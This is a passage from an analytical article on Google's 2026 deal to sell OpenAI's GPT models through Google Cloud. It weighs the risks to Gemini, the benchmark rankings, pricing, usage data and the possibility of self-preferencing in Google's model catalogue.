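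The plan to put OpenAI's models in Antigravity carries a different risk. A coding model's results depend partly on the tool that runs it, and Google can tune Antigravity to suit Gemini. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon, a Gemini model released in November, scored 59 on a test of coding agents when it ran in Antigravity. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 58 in Anthropic's own tool and cost more than twice as much per task. If developers can also run GPT in Antigravity, OpenAI will benefit from a tool that may have helped Gemini compete. But a developer who prefers GPT might otherwise leave Antigravity for Codex, and Google would lose the user as well as the Gemini usage.

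The threat to Google's search business is less direct. Scott's *Google Just Became Your Second Vendor* puts ChatGPT at a billion monthly users in June and Gemini at more than 950 million by Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call. A bank that uses GPT-6 on Google Cloud to read loan files doesn't add to ChatGPT's user count, but OpenAI could spend the money it gets from Google on ChatGPT. If customers spent $1 billion a quarter on GPT through Google, OpenAI would be about $2 billion a year better off at the rate in the earlier example. Amazon alone has agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, so Google's contribution is unlikely to decide how well ChatGPT competes with search.

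### Whether refusing would have protected Gemini

OpenAI was already selling its models through Amazon and Microsoft. The Google deal lets it reach customers of all three major American clouds, as Fried notes. Google couldn't have kept GPT away from anyone who really wanted it, and refusing to sell it would only have made GPT less convenient for Google's own customers.

This largely answers the worry about OpenAI's growth, but not the worry about Gemini. The inconvenience kept the insurer on Gemini, and Google removed it by selling OpenAI's models.

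Selling OpenAI's models may help Gemini by keeping customers on Google Cloud, because Google sells Gemini on only one other cloud, Oracle's. A retailer might want GPT for the hardest part of a purchasing agent and a cheaper model for the rest. It may well choose Gemini for the rest if it builds the agent on Google Cloud, but if it goes to Amazon to get GPT, it will choose from the models sold there, which don't include Gemini.

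Selling GPT helps Gemini only if many customers would leave Google without it. Suppose ten customers each spend $100,000 a year on Gemini, and each would move $30,000 of that to GPT if Google sold it. Gemini would then bring in $700,000. If Google refuses to sell GPT and the customers that stay keep spending $100,000 each, Gemini brings in the same amount if three leave and less if four or more do. But some of those that stay would buy GPT directly from OpenAI. If each moves $10,000 from Gemini to do so, Gemini brings in less than $700,000 once three customers have left.

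Three or four in ten is a lot of customers to lose over one developer's models, especially when Google Cloud also sells Claude. The share could be higher for new projects, which a company can start on any cloud without moving anything. For Gemini alone, refusing to sell OpenAI's models would probably have been safer in the short run. But Google Cloud would lose more than Gemini usage when a customer leaves, because the customer also takes its storage and databases. It can therefore reasonably accept losing some Gemini usage to keep a smaller number of customers.

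### Confidence or insurance

The analyst Mike Leone told Fried that he sees the deal as a sign of Google's confidence, because Gemini now has to win customers "with OpenAI sitting right next to it". A company that expected to lose that comparison would presumably avoid it.

The deal could also protect Google's cloud business if Gemini falls behind, because a cloud that sells every leading model can offer the best one whichever developer makes it. If Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each had the best model for a third of each year, a cloud with only Gemini would lack the best model for eight months of the year. Adding Claude would cut that to four months, and adding GPT as well would cut it to zero.

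Selling OpenAI's models protects Google Cloud when Gemini falls behind, because customers who switch to GPT there still pay Google. It doesn't protect Gemini, which customers can drop faster when GPT is in the same catalogue. Google already had half of this protection from selling Claude.

### Gemini's releases and rankings in 2026

Gemini was sometimes ahead and sometimes behind during 2026. The easiest way to track this is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and combines each model's results into one score.

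Gemini led early in the year. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that it scored 57, four points above Claude Opus 4.6, at less than half the cost. By April, Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

Google had suggested that its next Pro model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June, but it did not. Scott relays a Bloomberg report that the team was having trouble meeting its own performance goals. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. On 21 July Google released three models from its cheaper Flash family and only hinted at Gemini 4 (Constellation Research, *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4*, 2026).

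The Flash models were good at some tasks, such as operating a desktop computer. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 83 percent on OSWorld-Verified, which tests that ability, and beat GPT-5.6. But Scott advised companies that needed the strongest reasoning not to make Gemini their main supplier that quarter.

Based on past releases, 9to5Google (2026) expected Gemini 4 in November or December, but Google gave selected users Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and opened it to paying users about two weeks later. It was Google's first closed model above the Flash class in more than seven months. Artificial Analysis found in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that the model matched GPT-6 Astra.

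On 27 October, six days after the OpenAI deal, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version. The new version gives equal weight to knowledge work, programming, science and general reasoning, and relies more on private tests, according to 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 initially ranked first. The next day Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google at first gave Carbon only to selected users, beginning with organisations that defend against cyberattacks. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2, and Google released Neon a day later.

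| Date in 2026 | Best Gemini model on the index | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Joint first |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon, 53 | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| 27 October | Gemini 4 Argon, 50 | Seven points behind GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | First, two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon, 61 | Third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 |

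Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 57 points early in the year and 30 in September, presumably because the tests had become harder. Small differences don't mean much. Carbon took first place by one point, and by mid-November Artificial Analysis had raised its score by the same amount.

### What the timing can show

Because the index changed, it is hard to tell even how Gemini compared with OpenAI's models on the day of the deal. Argon was level with OpenAI's best model on Google Cloud in the September version, but the two models were seven points apart in the version published six days after the announcement.

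Google announced the deal when Gemini was recovering, which supports the view that it was confident in its own models. Sundar Pichai had said in July that he was "very excited" by the progress on Gemini 4, according to 9to5Google. By 21 October Argon was on sale and Carbon was a week from its launch, so Google must have had a good idea of how well Carbon would do. If Google had wanted GPT only to get through a weak period, it would have needed it more in July.

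Google may have agreed to sell OpenAI's models as insurance against Gemini falling behind. Companies usually negotiate a deal like this for months. OpenAI was not free to sign one until 27 April, and Gemini had no new flagship model from then until the end of September. If the talks took place over the summer, Google's managers were deciding whether to sell GPT while their own Pro model was late, and they may have concluded that the same could happen to a later model. Gemini did lose first place within three weeks of gaining it, though only to slightly better models.

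We can't tell from the timing whether Google was hedging after a bad summer or acting on confidence after a good September. Neither company has said when the talks began, and Google would have behaved much the same way in either case. It could easily have had both motives, since confidence in Gemini makes the deal look less risky and doubts about it make the deal look more useful. Google had also been adding competitors' models since 2023, whether Gemini was ahead or behind.

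How quickly Google adds OpenAI's later models would be better evidence of why it sells them. Google has most reason to hurry when Gemini is behind if it wants insurance, but if it is confident in Gemini, it should add them just as quickly when Gemini is ahead. Whether Google has added GPT-6.2 is still unconfirmed.

Google apparently doesn't sell Gemini on Amazon's or Microsoft's clouds, which is evidence against the view that it is sure Gemini wins whenever customers compare it with GPT. If Google were that sure, it would have little to fear from selling Gemini there. It may have kept Gemini off those clouds to attract customers to Google Cloud, but then its deal to sell OpenAI's models shows at most that it expects Gemini to do well on a platform it controls.

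### What Gemini and GPT cost

Customers could still choose Gemini for its price even when GPT is better. The table uses Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* for Gemini and OpenAI's price list for GPT, because Google's prices for GPT are not public. Google may well charge the same rates as OpenAI, as AWS does for GPT-6 Astra on requests that it can route anywhere in the world. The last column shows the price for the earlier example of a law firm that sends a 20,000-token contract and gets back a 1,000-token summary.

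| Model | Per million tokens sent | Per million tokens written | One contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon or Argon until 30 November 2026 | $2 | $10 | 5 cents |
| Gemini 4 Carbon or Argon from 1 December 2026 | $4 | $20 | 10 cents |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | 7.5 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | 25 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | 5 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.25 cents |

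During the preview's first weeks, Google's strongest models cost a fifth as much per token as OpenAI's strongest model in the catalogue. Since 1 December, they have cost two fifths as much.

Google's price advantage is smaller than it looks, because customers also pay for the tokens a model produces while working through a problem, and some models produce far more than others for the same job. In its September tests, Artificial Analysis found that Argon produced an average of 62,000 tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra 27,000. With Argon's launch discount, a task cost $1.99 on Argon and $3.26 on Astra. Now that the discount has ended, a task in those tests costs $3.98 on Argon, about a fifth more than on Astra.

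GPT-6.1 Sol looks like the greater threat to Gemini. In September, it scored one point less than Argon, which cost 2.7 times as much per task at half price and would cost more than five times as much at full price. On the new version of the index, Sol scored 55 and Argon 50. A Google Cloud customer who compared the two in late October could therefore find Sol better and cheaper. That customer could not benefit from many of Carbon's advantages over Sol, because Carbon was not yet open to everyone.

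Both companies have since improved their offers. Neon scored one point higher than Carbon in November and cost about 17 percent less per task at standard prices, according to Artificial Analysis. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If the saving is similar on other work, Gemini will lose much of the protection its price gives it once GPT-6.2 reaches Google Cloud.

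### Why the usage figures can't settle it

In October, Google's own model APIs were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, up 40 percent in one quarter. That growth can't show that GPT isn't hurting Gemini.

The Gemini usage data mostly covers the time before the deal, and GPT usage under the preview's limits was probably tiny. Even with general availability, the effect would be hard to see. In an earlier example, $1 billion a quarter of GPT sales came to about 1.5 billion tokens a minute. If 30 percent of those tokens replaced Gemini tokens, Gemini would lose 0.45 billion tokens a minute, compared with the roughly 9 billion a minute it had just added in a quarter.

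Growth in Gemini usage can also hide usage lost to GPT. If Gemini usage would have risen by 45 percent without GPT and rises by 40 percent with it, Google still reports a healthy increase. A shortage of machines makes the loss harder to detect, because when one customer leaves Gemini for GPT, another that was waiting for capacity can take its place, and total Gemini usage stays the same.

Token counts also don't measure success very well, because a model that writes twice as many tokens for the same job doubles its usage without gaining any new customers.

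Google could learn more from its own records. Because it chose which customers could join the preview, it can compare their Gemini spending with that of similar customers who couldn't use GPT. If spending in both groups was growing at the same rate before the preview and the preview group then falls behind, the difference is an estimate of how much spending Gemini has lost. The estimate would be rough, since customers who ask for early access to GPT are probably more inclined to switch than most. Google would also need to wait until customers in the preview could use GPT in live products.

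### How Google can favour Gemini

Google decides how customers see OpenAI's models and on what terms they can use them. Economists and regulators call it self-preferencing when a marketplace owner gives its own products an advantage over those of other sellers. Self-preferencing could reduce the harm to Gemini, though it would somewhat limit the choice that Google says it wants to give customers.

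| What Google controls | How it could help Gemini | What it had done by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defaults | Start users on Gemini in Antigravity and the Gemini agent | It had not said which model users will start with |
| Placement | Show Gemini first and make other models harder to find | It had named the platform after Gemini, and it lists partners' prices on a separate page |
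| Discounts | Cut prices for Gemini alone | It had halved the price of Carbon and Argon until 30 November, but its Flexible Savings Plans also cover competitors' models |
| Timing | Add competitors' new models and features late | It had launched GPT in a preview without zero data retention |

None of this proves that Google is treating OpenAI unfairly. Companies often discount their own new products, and previews usually lack some features. A delay could also come from OpenAI, whose new products still ship first on Microsoft's cloud. Google also treats GPT equally in its savings plans, which is evidence against unfair treatment.

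Google has a financial reason to favour Gemini. With the invented values used earlier, $100 of usage contributes $50 if the customer picks Gemini and $20 if it picks GPT, so Google gains $30 by persuading a GPT customer to switch. But if the customer gets annoyed and buys GPT and the services around it from another cloud, Google loses $35. Favouring Gemini pays only if at least 54 percent of the customers it affects switch to Gemini instead of leaving. If Gemini contributes $85 instead of $50, that figure falls to 35 percent.

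This gives Google more reason to promote Gemini through default settings than by leaving OpenAI's models out of its catalogue. Hardly anyone will leave a cloud because Antigravity starts with Gemini selected, and many users never change a default. A company that needs GPT-6.2 and can't find it in the catalogue is much more likely to go to Amazon.

Economists have studied the same conflict on shopping sites and app stores. In *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (2022), Andrei Hagiu, Tat-How Teh and Julian Wright built a mathematical model of a company that runs a marketplace and also sells on it. In their model, banning the company from selling there often helps the other sellers but hurts buyers, because the company's own product keeps the sellers' prices down. Where the company favours its own products or copies those of other sellers, rules against that conduct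 tend to work better than a complete ban.

This reasoning fits Model Garden fairly well. Cheap Gemini models put pressure on OpenAI to lower its prices, and a rule that forced Google to sell either Gemini or other companies' models, but not both, would leave customers with less choice. OpenAI also depends less on Google than a small shop does on Amazon, because it sells directly and through other clouds. That limits how much Google can disadvantage OpenAI's models before customers buy them elsewhere.

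A subtler problem is that a seller can copy the products it carries. Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu tracked products that outside sellers offered on Amazon and found, in *Competing with complementors* (2018), that Amazon had begun selling about 3 percent of them itself within ten months, mainly the successful ones. Google already has a product that competes with GPT, but as the seller it can presumably see which industries buy GPT and how much they use. It could learn where Gemini is losing without reading any prompts, and direct its engineers and salespeople there.

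In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for showing its own shopping service more prominently than competing ones in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. That case relied on Google's dominance in search. Google is smaller than Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, so a regulator would find it harder to bring a similar case if Google favored Gemini in Model Garden.

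In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, including Google's with Anthropic. They warned that such partnerships could give cloud providers sensitive technical and business information and make it harder for developers to switch clouds. The report focused more on investments and computing contracts than on how cloud providers present models in their catalogues. No regulator or customer appears to have complained publicly that Google, Amazon or Microsoft favours its own models in a catalogue. OpenAI is best placed to notice if Google starts to, because it can compare sales of the same models on Google Cloud and on Amazon.
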